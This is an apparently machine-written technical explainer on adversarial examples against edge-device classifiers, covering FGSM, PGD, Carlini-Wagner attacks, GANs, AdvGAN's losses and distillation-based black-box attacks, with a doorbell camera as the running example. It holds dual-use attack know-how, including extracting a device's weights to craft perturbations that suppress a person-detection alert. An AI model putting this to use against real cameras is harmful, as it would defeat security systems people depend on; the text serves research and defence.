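# Adversarial Examples Made by Generative Networks Against Machine Learning on Edge Devices

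## What is an adversarial example, and what is particular about a model that runs on a device?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. The alteration is usually so slight that a person would still label the altered photograph or recording correctly. Many attacks compute each alteration separately, using the gradients of the target model. Others train a generator, a neural network that, once trained, outputs an alteration for any new input in a single pass. Both kinds of attack are relevant to edge devices, which are the phones, cameras, voice assistants and small sensors that run a model on their own hardware instead of sending data to a datacentre.

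Suppose a doorbell camera runs a small neural network that gives each frame, x, a score for "person". The camera sends an alert when the score passes 0.5. This network is the target model in an attack. When a visitor stands at the door, the score is 0.92. An attacker adds a faint pattern to the frame, called the perturbation δ, and the score for x + δ drops to 0.08. The homeowner gets no alert, although anyone who looked at the frame would see the visitor. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives preventing a smart camera from raising the alarm as one motive for attacking a device.

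The story leaves out how the pattern gets into the frame. In most experiments, the researcher edits the image file. This is much harder for someone on the doorstep, who would have to wear the pattern or stick it to something and hope that it still works after the lens and lighting change how it looks.

When a model has more than two classes, it matters which wrong label the attacker gets. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label t that the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may achieve very little. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that it can succeed by getting a Siberian husky labelled an Alaskan malamute, whereas a targeted attack can aim to have the dog labelled an aeroplane.

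### Budgets and success rates

Without a limit on δ the task is trivial, since the attacker could replace the whole frame with a picture of an empty porch. The perturbation budget sets the limit. An L-infinity budget caps the change to every single value in the input, and an L2 budget caps the total, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon.$$

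Researchers usually scale pixels to run from 0 to 1, and a common L-infinity budget for images is 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by up to eight levels. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because pixel values can't go below 0.

The two kinds of budget permit different changes to an image. Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. If every value moves by eight levels, the L2 size of the perturbation is about 16.2. The same L2 size allows an attacker to switch only 264 values from fully off to fully on. So a success rate under one budget does not convert into a success rate under the other. Neither budget matches human eyesight exactly, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge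 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this is true of every distance measure in use.

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted, and it depends on which images are counted. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then flips 400 of those 800, the success rate is 50% over the images the model had right. The error rate over the whole test set is 60%, assuming the 200 original mistakes stay mistakes, and another researcher might report the same experiment as 40% accuracy under attack. For targeted attacks, the success rate also depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

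### Three attacks that follow the gradient

The reference attacks all start from the loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when a model with weights θ gives the input x its correct label y. Training reduces this loss by changing the weights while the data stay fixed, whereas these attacks keep the weights fixed and use the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel to change the input.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

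$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, so almost every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both this untargeted attack and a targeted version, which uses the loss for a chosen label t and subtracts the step, so that the input moves towards t.

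Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is the weighted sum w·x, to explain why one crude step can be enough. The perturbation ε sign(w) pushes every term in the same direction, so with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score moves by εmn. With the 268,203 inputs from above, weights that all have size 0.01, and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 84. Random noise that shifts each value up or down by the same eight levels mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by about 0.16. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easier to train.

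Their early results fit that account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. This ε is about eight times 8/255, and is reasonable for MNIST only because the digits are nearly pure black and white.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

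$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge after each step. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 levels and steps of 2 levels, with seven steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. The attack begins at a random point inside the budget. To check whether the starting point mattered, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better. The evidence comes from two small datasets,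 but PGD remains the benchmark attack.

A model tested only with a one-step attack can seem more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss, they search for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label. Their L2 attack solves, separately for each input,

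$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where Z(x') holds the model's raw class scores. The function f is positive as long as some other class outscores t, and the number κ sets how large a lead the attacker demands. A binary search finds a value of c that balances the two terms, and a change of variables keeps every pixel in range. On the networks they tested, the attack succeeded on every image, including networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. That defence had looked strong because the attacks against it were weak, a pattern that recurs throughout this literature.

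Rounding can undo perturbations this small, because the optimiser works with continuous values but an image file stores whole-number pixel values. Carlini and Wagner round the images before counting successes, and repair failures by adjusting one pixel at a time. Not every author does this, and success rates for unrounded images are measured on images that cannot be saved exactly in an ordinary 8-bit format.

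The attacks also differ in how much computation they need. FGSM needs one gradient computation per image, and the hardest CIFAR-10 test by Mądry and colleagues needs 20. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their objective, they ran 20 values of c for 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 in all, though most runs were nearly finished after the first thousand. A trained generator computes no gradients during an attack. This is its main attraction, but it has to be weighed against how much strength the attack loses.

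### What the attacker knows

All three methods need the gradient, and therefore access to the weights, which researchers call white-box access. Black-box access means that the attacker lacks the weights, but researchers use the term for different situations. In the doorbell case, an attacker might see the score itself (0.92, then 0.90, then 0.85) and learn from each change whether a pattern helps. Or the attacker might see only the label, alert or no alert. An attacker who has never touched the camera and gets one try at somebody else's front door sees neither. Wiyatno and colleagues define a black-box attack as one in which the attacker sees the model's outputs, whereas in the black-box tests by Mądry and colleagues the attacker sends the target no queries and works entirely on other networks.

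Such a stand-in is called a surrogate model. The attacker controls it and can read its weights and gradients. The attacker makes adversarial examples against the surrogate and relies on transferability, the tendency of examples made for one model to fool another. The attack works much better when the surrogate closely resembles the target. The attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD computed on its own weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separate copy trained with the same method, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images, which is just below its accuracy on unmodified images. A device that contains the actual model therefore offers an attacker the best possible surrogate.

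### Generative adversarial networks

Most attack generators descend from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which its inventors designed for something else: producing new images that look like those in a training set. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. A generator G turns random noise z into an image. A discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training adjusts both networks on one objective, in opposite directions:

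$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term is high when D gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when D gives generated images a low one. If D is right with 90% confidence on both kinds of image, the value is about −0.21. If D can do no better than answer one half every time, the value falls to −log 4, about −1.39. The inventors proved that, for networks with unlimited capacity, this is the lowest value the generator can force, and that the generator reaches it only when its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

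In practice, training alternates between one or more gradient steps for the discriminator and one for the generator, whose gradient is backpropagated through the discriminator. This gradient is small early in training because the generated images are so poor that D(G(z)) is close to zero, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. The usual remedy is to train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. With a standard sigmoid output, this makes the gradient 99 times as large at D(G(z)) = 0.01.

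The proof does not carry over to real networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the classical convergence theorems do not apply because the objective is non-convex in the generator's weights and non-concave in the discriminator's. One known failure is collapse, in which the generator maps many different noise inputs to the same image.

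In a GAN, "adversarial" refers to the competition between the generator and the discriminator, and an ordinary GAN image is not meant to fool any other classifier. Attack generators such as AdvGAN keep the discriminator, which pushes the output towards realism, and add the target model as a third network.

### From a trained network to a device

Isakov and colleagues give privacy, power consumption and delay as reasons to run models on devices. For a doorbell, another reason is that home internet connections fail. Developers usually train the model on large machines that compute in 32-bit floating point, then convert it to a format that a small runtime can execute. TensorFlow Lite is the best-known such runtime; Google renamed it LiteRT in 2024, as The Stack reports. According to Google's *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms*, more than 100,000 applications use it.

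At this stage the developer can also quantise the model, which means storing and computing its values in few bits, typically as 8-bit integers (int8). The formula is

$$q = \mathrm{round}(x/s) + z, \qquad x \approx s\,(q - z).$$

The scale s is the real-valued distance between neighbouring integers, and the zero-point z is the integer that represents exactly zero. Integers outside the range −128 to 127 are clipped to that range. Suppose the values in one layer run from −1.0 to 4.1. Dividing that range into 255 steps gives s = 0.02, and z = −78 maps −1.0 to −128 and 4.1 to 127. A value of 0.507 becomes round(25.35) − 78 = −53, which converts back to 0.50. Within the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, or 0.01. In Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, the zero-point for weights is always 0, while the values passed between layers have their own zero-point.

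*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) introduced the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted. It lets a device multiply 8-bit integers, add up the products in a 32-bit integer, and scale the sum back down to 8 bits without floating-point arithmetic. The model shrinks to a quarter of its size. ResNet-50, a standard image network, lost 1.5 points of ImageNet accuracy (76.4% to 74.9%), and Inception v3 lost three. On one core of a 2017 phone processor, a small face detector's processing time fell from 44 to 28 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for live video.

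A developer can round the weights after training, but Jacob and colleagues found that this makes small models much less accurate. They instead simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. This can also move the weights further from any floating-point version that an attacker might use as a surrogate, whereas rounding after training produces a close copy of the floating-point model.

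The converted file can run on very different hardware. A phone has a general processor, a graphics processor and often a neural processing unit (NPU). *Building real-world on-device AI with LiteRT and NPU* (Parikh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one runtime that covers all three. Cameras and robots may carry a separate accelerator, such as Google's Edge TPU, the Hailo-8 or an NVIDIA Jetson module. Microcontrollers, such as Arm's Cortex-M series, are the least powerful of these devices and may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. A network with 250,000 weights takes up a megabyte in floating point and a quarter of that in int8, so a model often fits on these chips only if it is quantised.

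The first difference for an attacker is that a model on a device uses different arithmetic. The model in the doorbell differs slightly from the one its developer trained, and it may behave slightly differently from the same file on another chip. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* defines int8 without a zero-point and rounds ties to the nearest even integer, so 2.5 becomes 2, while the rule that Jacob and colleagues follow rounds ties away from zero and gives 3. TensorFlow's developers accept in their specification that some hardware will deviate slightly from it and produce results that are not bit-exact. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack gets no useful gradient through it unless the attacker works around the problem. Only experiments can show whether any of this stops an attack.

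The customer also holds the model file. A company that runs its model in a datacentre can log and limit queries and keep the weights private. The owner of a phone or camera can test many inputs without anyone noticing, and may be able to copy the file. Isakov and colleagues rank the possible levels of access, from ordinary use of the device's sensors and network interface, through measuring timing or power consumption, to probing the circuit board and opening the chip. They add that adversarial examples are much easier to find once the attacker has the model. An attacker who extracts the weights has white-box access to a product whose maker may have planned only for black-box attacks.

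Finally, a manufacturer ships the same file on thousands or millions of units. A datacentre model also serves many users, but with a device an attacker can buy one doorbell, develop an attack on it in private, even if that destroys the unit, and then use the attack against a neighbour's doorbell that runs the same weights on the same chip. This suits a generator because most of the computation goes into training it, and each further use takes very little. A manufacturer can replace a datacentre model in an afternoon, but a fix for the doorbell has to reach every unit, including those that nobody has updated since installation.

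## How does a generative adversarial network learn to produce adversarial inputs?

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, the founding design among attack generators. An ordinary GAN generator turns random noise into an image, whereas AdvGAN's generator G takes a real image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the attacker adds to x to get the altered image x′ = x + G(x). During training, the discriminator D estimates whether x′ is an unaltered image, and the target model f classifies it. Gradients from both networks flow back to G.

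Xiao and colleagues based the architectures of G and D on those used in image-to-image translation, where a network turns one picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. Such a network fits the task because a perturbation needs the same height, width and colour channels as the image it alters.

### The three losses

Training adjusts G to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{fool}} + \alpha L_{\text{real}} + \beta L_{\text{size}}.$$

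The fooling loss, L_fool, measures how far f is from giving the attacker's chosen label t. In general, it is the loss function used to train f, with t in place of the true label. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues instead used the function from Carlini and Wagner's attack, with κ set to zero. This loss is the highest score f gives any other label minus its score for t, or zero once t scores highest.

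The realism loss is the GAN objective with altered images where the generated ones used to be:

$$L_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big).$$

In practice they replaced the logarithms with squares, because earlier work had found that this makes GAN training more stable. D then learns to output 1 for originals and 0 for altered images, and G's part of the loss is (D(x′) − 1)². The originals come from the true class of x. So if the attacker wants a cat labelled as a truck, the fooling loss pulls the image towards images that f classifies as trucks, while the realism loss pulls it back towards other pictures of cats.

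The third loss limits the size of the perturbation:

$$L_{\text{size}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The hinge loss is zero until the L2 size of the perturbation reaches the bound c, then rises in a straight line. This limit is soft, since G can exceed c when doing so lowers the total loss. For their tests, Xiao and colleagues instead compare all attacks under a hard L-infinity limit of 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and eight levels for CIFAR-10. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full 0.3 has an L2 size of 8.4. The paper doesn't give the values of c, α and β or explain how it enforces the L-infinity limit, which is usually done by clipping each value of G(x). Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose these settings, and the results can depend heavily on them.

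A calculation for one image shows how the terms interact. All of the numbers are illustrative. Suppose c = 3, α = 1 and β = 10. The strongest rival class has a raw score of 5 and the target class a score of 2. D outputs 0.3, and the perturbation has an L2 size of 3.5. G's loss is

$$(5-2) \;+\; 1\times(0.3-1)^2 \;+\; 10\times(3.5-3) \;=\; 3 + 0.49 + 5 \;=\; 8.49.$$

The fooling term pushes G towards changes that raise the target's score and lower the rival's. The realism term pushes it towards changes that bring D's output closer to 1, and the hinge pushes it to shrink the whole perturbation. The hinge has the strongest effect here. Cutting the perturbation's size by 0.1 lowers the loss by 1.0, whereas raising the target's score by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.1, and moving D's output from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by 0.13. At this point G will mostly learn to make smaller perturbations, even if they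 fool f slightly less.

Some thousands of steps later, the target class might lead by 4.5 to 4 for the same image, with a size of 2.9 and a D output of 0.45. The fooling term and the hinge are now both zero, and the only loss left is (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30. From here on, only the discriminator's term changes G. It makes x′ look more like an original until the target class loses its lead and the fooling term becomes positive again. Images trained under this loss should therefore tend to settle near the boundary between two labels. A narrow lead is enough to fool the exact model used in training, but it may not be enough if the copy on a device computes slightly different scores. A larger κ would have required a wider lead.

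### One round of training

Xiao and colleagues write the training as a contest, in which G minimises the total and D maximises it, without listing the individual steps. *AdvGAN++* (2019), which describes a successor, spells out the order, with the discriminator first. Applied to AdvGAN, one round goes as follows:

1. G computes a perturbation for each image in a batch (128 images in the original experiments), and the program adds it to the image.
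2. D takes one gradient step that makes it better at separating the originals from the altered versions. G stays fixed.
3. The altered images pass through f and through the updated D. The program adds up the three losses and traces their gradient back through both networks, into the pixels and from there into the weights of G, which takes one step. The weights of f never change.

The chain rule makes the link to gradient attacks explicit. With θ for the weights of G, the update follows

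$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[J_\theta(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{G(x)}\mathcal{L}\Big],$$

where J_θ(x) records how each pixel of the perturbation changes with each weight. The vector on the right, the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel, is the same kind of quantity that FGSM uses. FGSM takes its sign, alters one image and starts afresh on the next. AdvGAN converts it into a change in weights that all images share. A change that helps on one image and does harm on most others cancels out in the average, so what accumulates in G is a rule for turning images into perturbations.

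*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) defines an ideal attack function, which maps every input to the best perturbation within an L2 limit, and treats AdvGAN's generator as a neural network that approximates this function for a loss combining fooling and realism. This implies that a generator can at best match a perfect search carried out separately for each image under the same loss. A network of limited size, trained on a limited set of images, will usually do worse.

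Once training ends, the attacker can discard the target model f and the discriminator D and keep only the generator G. Xiao and colleagues coined the term "semi-white-box" for this kind of attack because the attacker needs the target's weights only while training the generator.

In the formulas, G receives the image but not the label t. A generator trained for "truck" therefore only produces inputs meant to be classified as trucks, and an attacker who wants ten different target labels needs ten generators or a design that takes the label as an extra input. In one test on ImageNet-style photographs, Xiao and colleagues gave every image its own random target but don't explain how they did this.

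Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN worked on all the undefended models they tried when it had access to the target's weights during training. Its targeted success rates were 97.9%, 97.1% and 98.3% on three MNIST networks, labelled A, B and C. On CIFAR-10, they were 94.7% for a 32-layer ResNet and 99.3% for a wider variant. The researchers don't state whether these rates exclude images that the model already misclassified or that already belonged to the target class. Second-hand citations of these figures are also worth checking, because *AdvGAN++* gives AdvGAN's rate on model C as 97.9%, which is the original figure for model A.

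### What the discriminator contributes

A GAN is hard to train, so it matters whether the discriminator improves the attack. Xiao and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing parts of the loss while keeping the perturbation budget at 0.3. When they trained G on the fooling loss plus a plain penalty on the perturbation's L2 size, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of images. That loss resembles one Baluja and Fischer had used in an earlier attack generator with no discriminator. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge loss raised the success rate to 91.1%, and the full loss, which adds the discriminator, raised it to 98.3%.

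The hinge improves the result from 86.2% to 91.1% because it penalizes G only for perturbation beyond c, so G can use the full amount allowed. A plain penalty applies to any perturbation, however small.

The further 7.2 points are harder to explain. The discriminator doesn't reward G for fooling f or allow larger perturbations. Its loss term often conflicts with the fooling loss, so one would expect the success rate to stay level or drop. Perhaps the discriminator helps during training. For instance, it still supplies a gradient when the other two terms are zero, which may move G out of poor solutions. Or the unreported weights may have suited the full loss better than the reduced versions. The paper gives one number per version, with no repeat runs. The comparison probably covers a single network, since the 98.3% matches the paper's figure for model C. The ablation also reports only success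 rates, so it doesn't show whether the discriminator makes altered images look more real, which is its stated purpose.

Other researchers have since removed the discriminator from similar attacks. In *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) adapted AdvGAN++ to protect people's photographs from face recognition. Their generator altered a face so that the target model, a version of the recogniser FaceNet, classified it as the actor Nicolas Cage. With white-box access during training, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the discriminator. Removing the discriminator cut each pass over the training data from 20 minutes to 15 and made training stable enough for a tenfold higher learning rate.

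Merrigan and Smeaton also found that the discriminator gave a probability of about 0.5 to every image, altered or not. They infer that it could not have taught the generator to make changes harder to detect. The final value alone doesn't support this inference, because GAN theory also predicts 0.5 after successful training. The discriminator may have learned nothing, or it may have learned to detect changes until the generator improved enough to fool it.

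Another result in the table suggests that the discriminator did have some effect. Slightly blurring the altered faces, a basic defence, reduced the success rate from 0.98 to 0.87 with the discriminator and from 0.98 to 0.59 without it. Blurring removes fine detail, so the generator trained alone may have relied more on fine-grained noise. The comparison uses only one trained model of each kind, and a second run could shrink the gap. For a camera that compresses or smooths its frames, though, this gap would matter more than the tie on unblurred images.

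Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021) argue against using a discriminator in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*. They say it only guarantees that another network can't tell the images apart, whereas human eyes work differently and won't notice a perturbation that is small enough. They add that it is hard to get good results by training G and D against each other, and their own tests of AdvGAN support this. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their untargeted white-box version cut the accuracy of the classifier GoogLeNet from 90.4% to 16.0% and that of DenseNet121 from 86.3% to 10.8%. But accuracy stayed at 94.0% for ResNet18, 91.1% for EfficientNet-B0 and 93.7% for MobileNetV2. The last two belong to families designed to be small and efficient, which makes them typical candidates for edge devices.

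In the three failed runs, the altered images scored 1.0 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical, so G had apparently learned to change almost nothing. Leaving the image alone gives the discriminator nothing to detect and keeps the hinge loss at zero, so nearly all of the remaining loss is the fooling loss. In the illustrative numbers from above, an untouched image on which the rival class leads by 5, with D undecided at 0.5, has a total loss of 5 + 0.25 + 0 = 5.25. The half-finished perturbation has a loss of 8.49, so a generator's loss can rise when it starts to perturb the image.

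Those three networks are still vulnerable. Lu and colleagues cut their accuracy to between 8.5% and 11.1% with their own generator, which has no discriminator, and FGSM did about as well. The comparison with AdvGAN doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because their generator also uses a different fooling loss and an extra module that concentrates the perturbation on the main object. They may also have spent less effort tuning AdvGAN, since it was a competing method. AdvGAN's failures do show that its high success rates depend on training it correctly.

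*Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) trains a generator to spoil the output of face-swapping software, and reports that images look much better with a discriminator than without one. It supports this with example pictures but gives no measured score for the comparison.

These findings conflict less than they appear to if the discriminator's usefulness depends on the size of the perturbation. A very small perturbation causes little visible damage for a discriminator to prevent. When larger changes are allowed, G can fool f in many ways, some of which visibly degrade the image, and something has to steer it away from those. Merrigan and Smeaton found that without the discriminator, their images deteriorated rapidly as they allowed larger changes to each pixel.

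The size of the budget also affects how to interpret the best-known evidence for AdvGAN's realism. Xiao and colleagues altered 100 photographs to fool Inception v3, and all 100 attacks succeeded. They then showed 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pairs of original and altered images. Participants saw each pair for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. They picked the altered image in 49.4% of 500 choices, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

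The L-infinity budget in this test was 0.01, or about two and a half levels out of 255, less than a third of the common 8/255. Few people could spot a change of that size in two seconds, whatever method produced it. The study had no comparison images made by FGSM or by a generator without a discriminator, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to AdvGAN. The reported margin of ±1.96 percentage points also looks too narrow. For 500 independent choices, the usual 95% margin is about ±4.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% to 54%. On MNIST, with its budget of 0.3, the changes are visible. Xiao and colleagues describe the digits as somewhat highlighted by the perturbation. A discriminator would plausibly encourage this, since stray marks on the plain background are easier to detect than thicker strokes.

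### Attacking a model without its weights

Training G requires the gradient of f, so an attacker who can't read the target's weights needs a surrogate model. AdvGAN builds one by distillation, which means training a network to reproduce another network's outputs. Let b be the black-box target and f the surrogate. The attacker feeds images to b, records the answers, and trains f to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x),\, b(x)\big),$$

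where H is the cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement between two sets of class probabilities. In the experiments these images did not overlap with the data used to train b. G then trains against f exactly as before. Xiao and colleagues call this static distillation, because the surrogate is finished before the generator's training starts.

This method is weak because f has learned to agree with b only on ordinary images. The two can differ widely on other inputs, and G is trained to produce such inputs that f labels t. Many of these will be mistakes that only f makes. Suppose that G alters a handwritten 4 so that f gives the label 9 a probability of 0.9. If b still gives the label 4 a probability of 0.9 on the same altered image, the attack has fooled the surrogate but not the target.

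Dynamic distillation corrects this by alternating two steps:

1. Train G and D for a while against the current surrogate, continuing from their previous weights.
2. Send the new altered images to b, record its answers, and train the surrogate on these together with the original images:

$$f_i = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x), b(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x + G_i(x)),\, b(x + G_i(x))\big).$$

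For the altered 4, assume that both models give their remaining 0.1 to the other digit. The disagreement on this image is about 2.08, compared with 0.33 if the surrogate matched b exactly. The second step reduces this disagreement, so the surrogate labels the image as a 4 again and G has to alter it differently to fool the surrogate. Repeating the cycle removes the flaws that only the surrogate has and leaves those it shares with the target. This is a little like adversarial training, but the surrogate learns b's answers rather than the correct labels, so if an altered image fools b, the surrogate learns the same wrong answer.

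Xiao and colleagues report these targeted success rates, all in per cent:

| Target model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success with weights | Success, dynamic distillation | Success, static distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 30.7 |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2 | 97.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 92.4 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 10.3 |
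| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.0 | 99.3 | 81.8 | 13.3 |

Updating the surrogate on the generator's own output raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4% against model A, and from 10.3% to 78.5% against the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The 10.3% with a static surrogate may not reflect any effect of the attack. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if the count includes images that already belong to the target class, a perturbation with no effect would score about 10%.

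Static distillation did much better against model C, at 87.3%, probably because the surrogate had model C's architecture. An attacker who knows what kind of network a product contains may therefore have a better chance of success than 30.7%. Many manufacturers disclose this information, and an attacker can otherwise guess from a short list of popular mobile designs. The paper's summary contrasts dynamic distillation with static rates of "30% and 10%", the lowest in each group.

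The dynamic version still does worse than an attack with access to the weights, by four to seven points on MNIST and 16 to 18 on CIFAR-10, where the images are more complex. G trains on a surrogate, and its output has to transfer to b. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* likewise describes the procedure as a game between the generator and the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues present the method as a black-box attack that doesn't depend on transferability, which is true in the sense that the attacker doesn't have to hope that an unrelated model has the same flaws. The queries make the surrogate match b more closely on the inputs where G needs it.

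The attacker in these tests has a good deal of access to b. The attacker sends new images to b in every cycle, and Xiao and colleagues don't report the total number of queries. With 10,000 images, each full pass of the second step requires another 10,000 queries. This is a serious obstacle when the target is an online service, but a minor one when the attacker owns the device. The loss is also calculated from b's outputs, and it works best if those are full class probabilities. Xiao and colleagues don't report separate results for an attacker who sees only labels, which is all that a doorbell's alert shows.

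### What the speed figures measure

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds for the same number, and an optimisation attack of the Carlini–Wagner type took more than three hours. These times exclude training AdvGAN's generator. The researchers acknowledge that training adds overhead but don't quantify it.

How much this omission matters depends on which attack the generator is compared with. Suppose training takes one hour. The generator saves at least 0.05 seconds per 1,000 images compared with FGSM, so the attacker would have to alter 60 to 72 million images to recover that hour. The reasons to prefer a generator to FGSM are therefore that it no longer needs the target's weights and that one-step attacks are weak, not that it is faster. The optimisation attack takes more than ten seconds per image, so compared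 with that attack, the generator recovers the hour after about 330 images.

Merrigan and Smeaton report that their generator altered a face in about 0.025 seconds, while Fawkes, an iterative tool for the same purpose that needs no training by its user, took eight seconds. Each pass over the generator's training data took 20 minutes, roughly the time Fawkes would need to alter 150 faces.

The generator can be small as well. Merrigan and Smeaton's original had 22 million weights and took up 85.5 megabytes. They distilled it into a different architecture with about two million weights, which took up 8 megabytes and had the same success rate of 0.98. They wanted people to be able to run it on a smartphone before posting their pictures. A small generator would also help an attacker who has access to a point between a camera and its classifier and has to alter live video. At 30 frames a second,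 the attacker has 33 milliseconds for each frame, which is too short for a search that takes seconds but long enough for a single pass through a small network.

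## What did later generators change, and do they beat gradient attacks?

Most later generators are designed to overcome two limits of AdvGAN. Each AdvGAN generator handles only one target label, and its perturbations are much less reliable against a model that wasn't used in training. Four of the later designs, AdvGAN++, AI-GAN, GE-AdvGAN and NODE-AdvGAN, are true generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a discriminator alongside the generator. The others train only a generator, against a fixed classifier, though people often call them GAN attacks too.

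### Generators without a discriminator

The generator-only design is older than AdvGAN. Baluja and Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks used a fooling term and a plain size penalty, much like the reduced loss that Xiao and colleagues tested. Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), by Poursaeed and colleagues, extended the idea to universal perturbations, where one fixed pattern must fool the model on many images. An attacker can run such a generator once, save the pattern and add it to every later frame.

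For an untargeted attack, GAP trains the generator to minimise the negative cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{GAP}} = -\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\, y\big),$$

where f is the surrogate model, x′ the altered image and y its true label. The loss falls as f becomes less confident in y. "Adversarial" in GAP's name refers to the perturbations.

### Richer inputs and more target labels

*AdvGAN++* changes what the generator receives. It runs the image through the target model as far as the last convolutional layer, then gives the generator the resulting features together with random noise. The reasoning is that adversarial noise disturbs these internal features more easily than it disturbs pixels, so they make a better starting point. The generator outputs a whole image instead of a perturbation, and its loss is

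$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\, M_y(x') + \beta\, \|x - x'\|_2,$$

where M_y(x′) is the probability that the target model gives the true label. This design gives up one of AdvGAN's advantages. The attacker needs the target's feature layers for every new image, not only during training.

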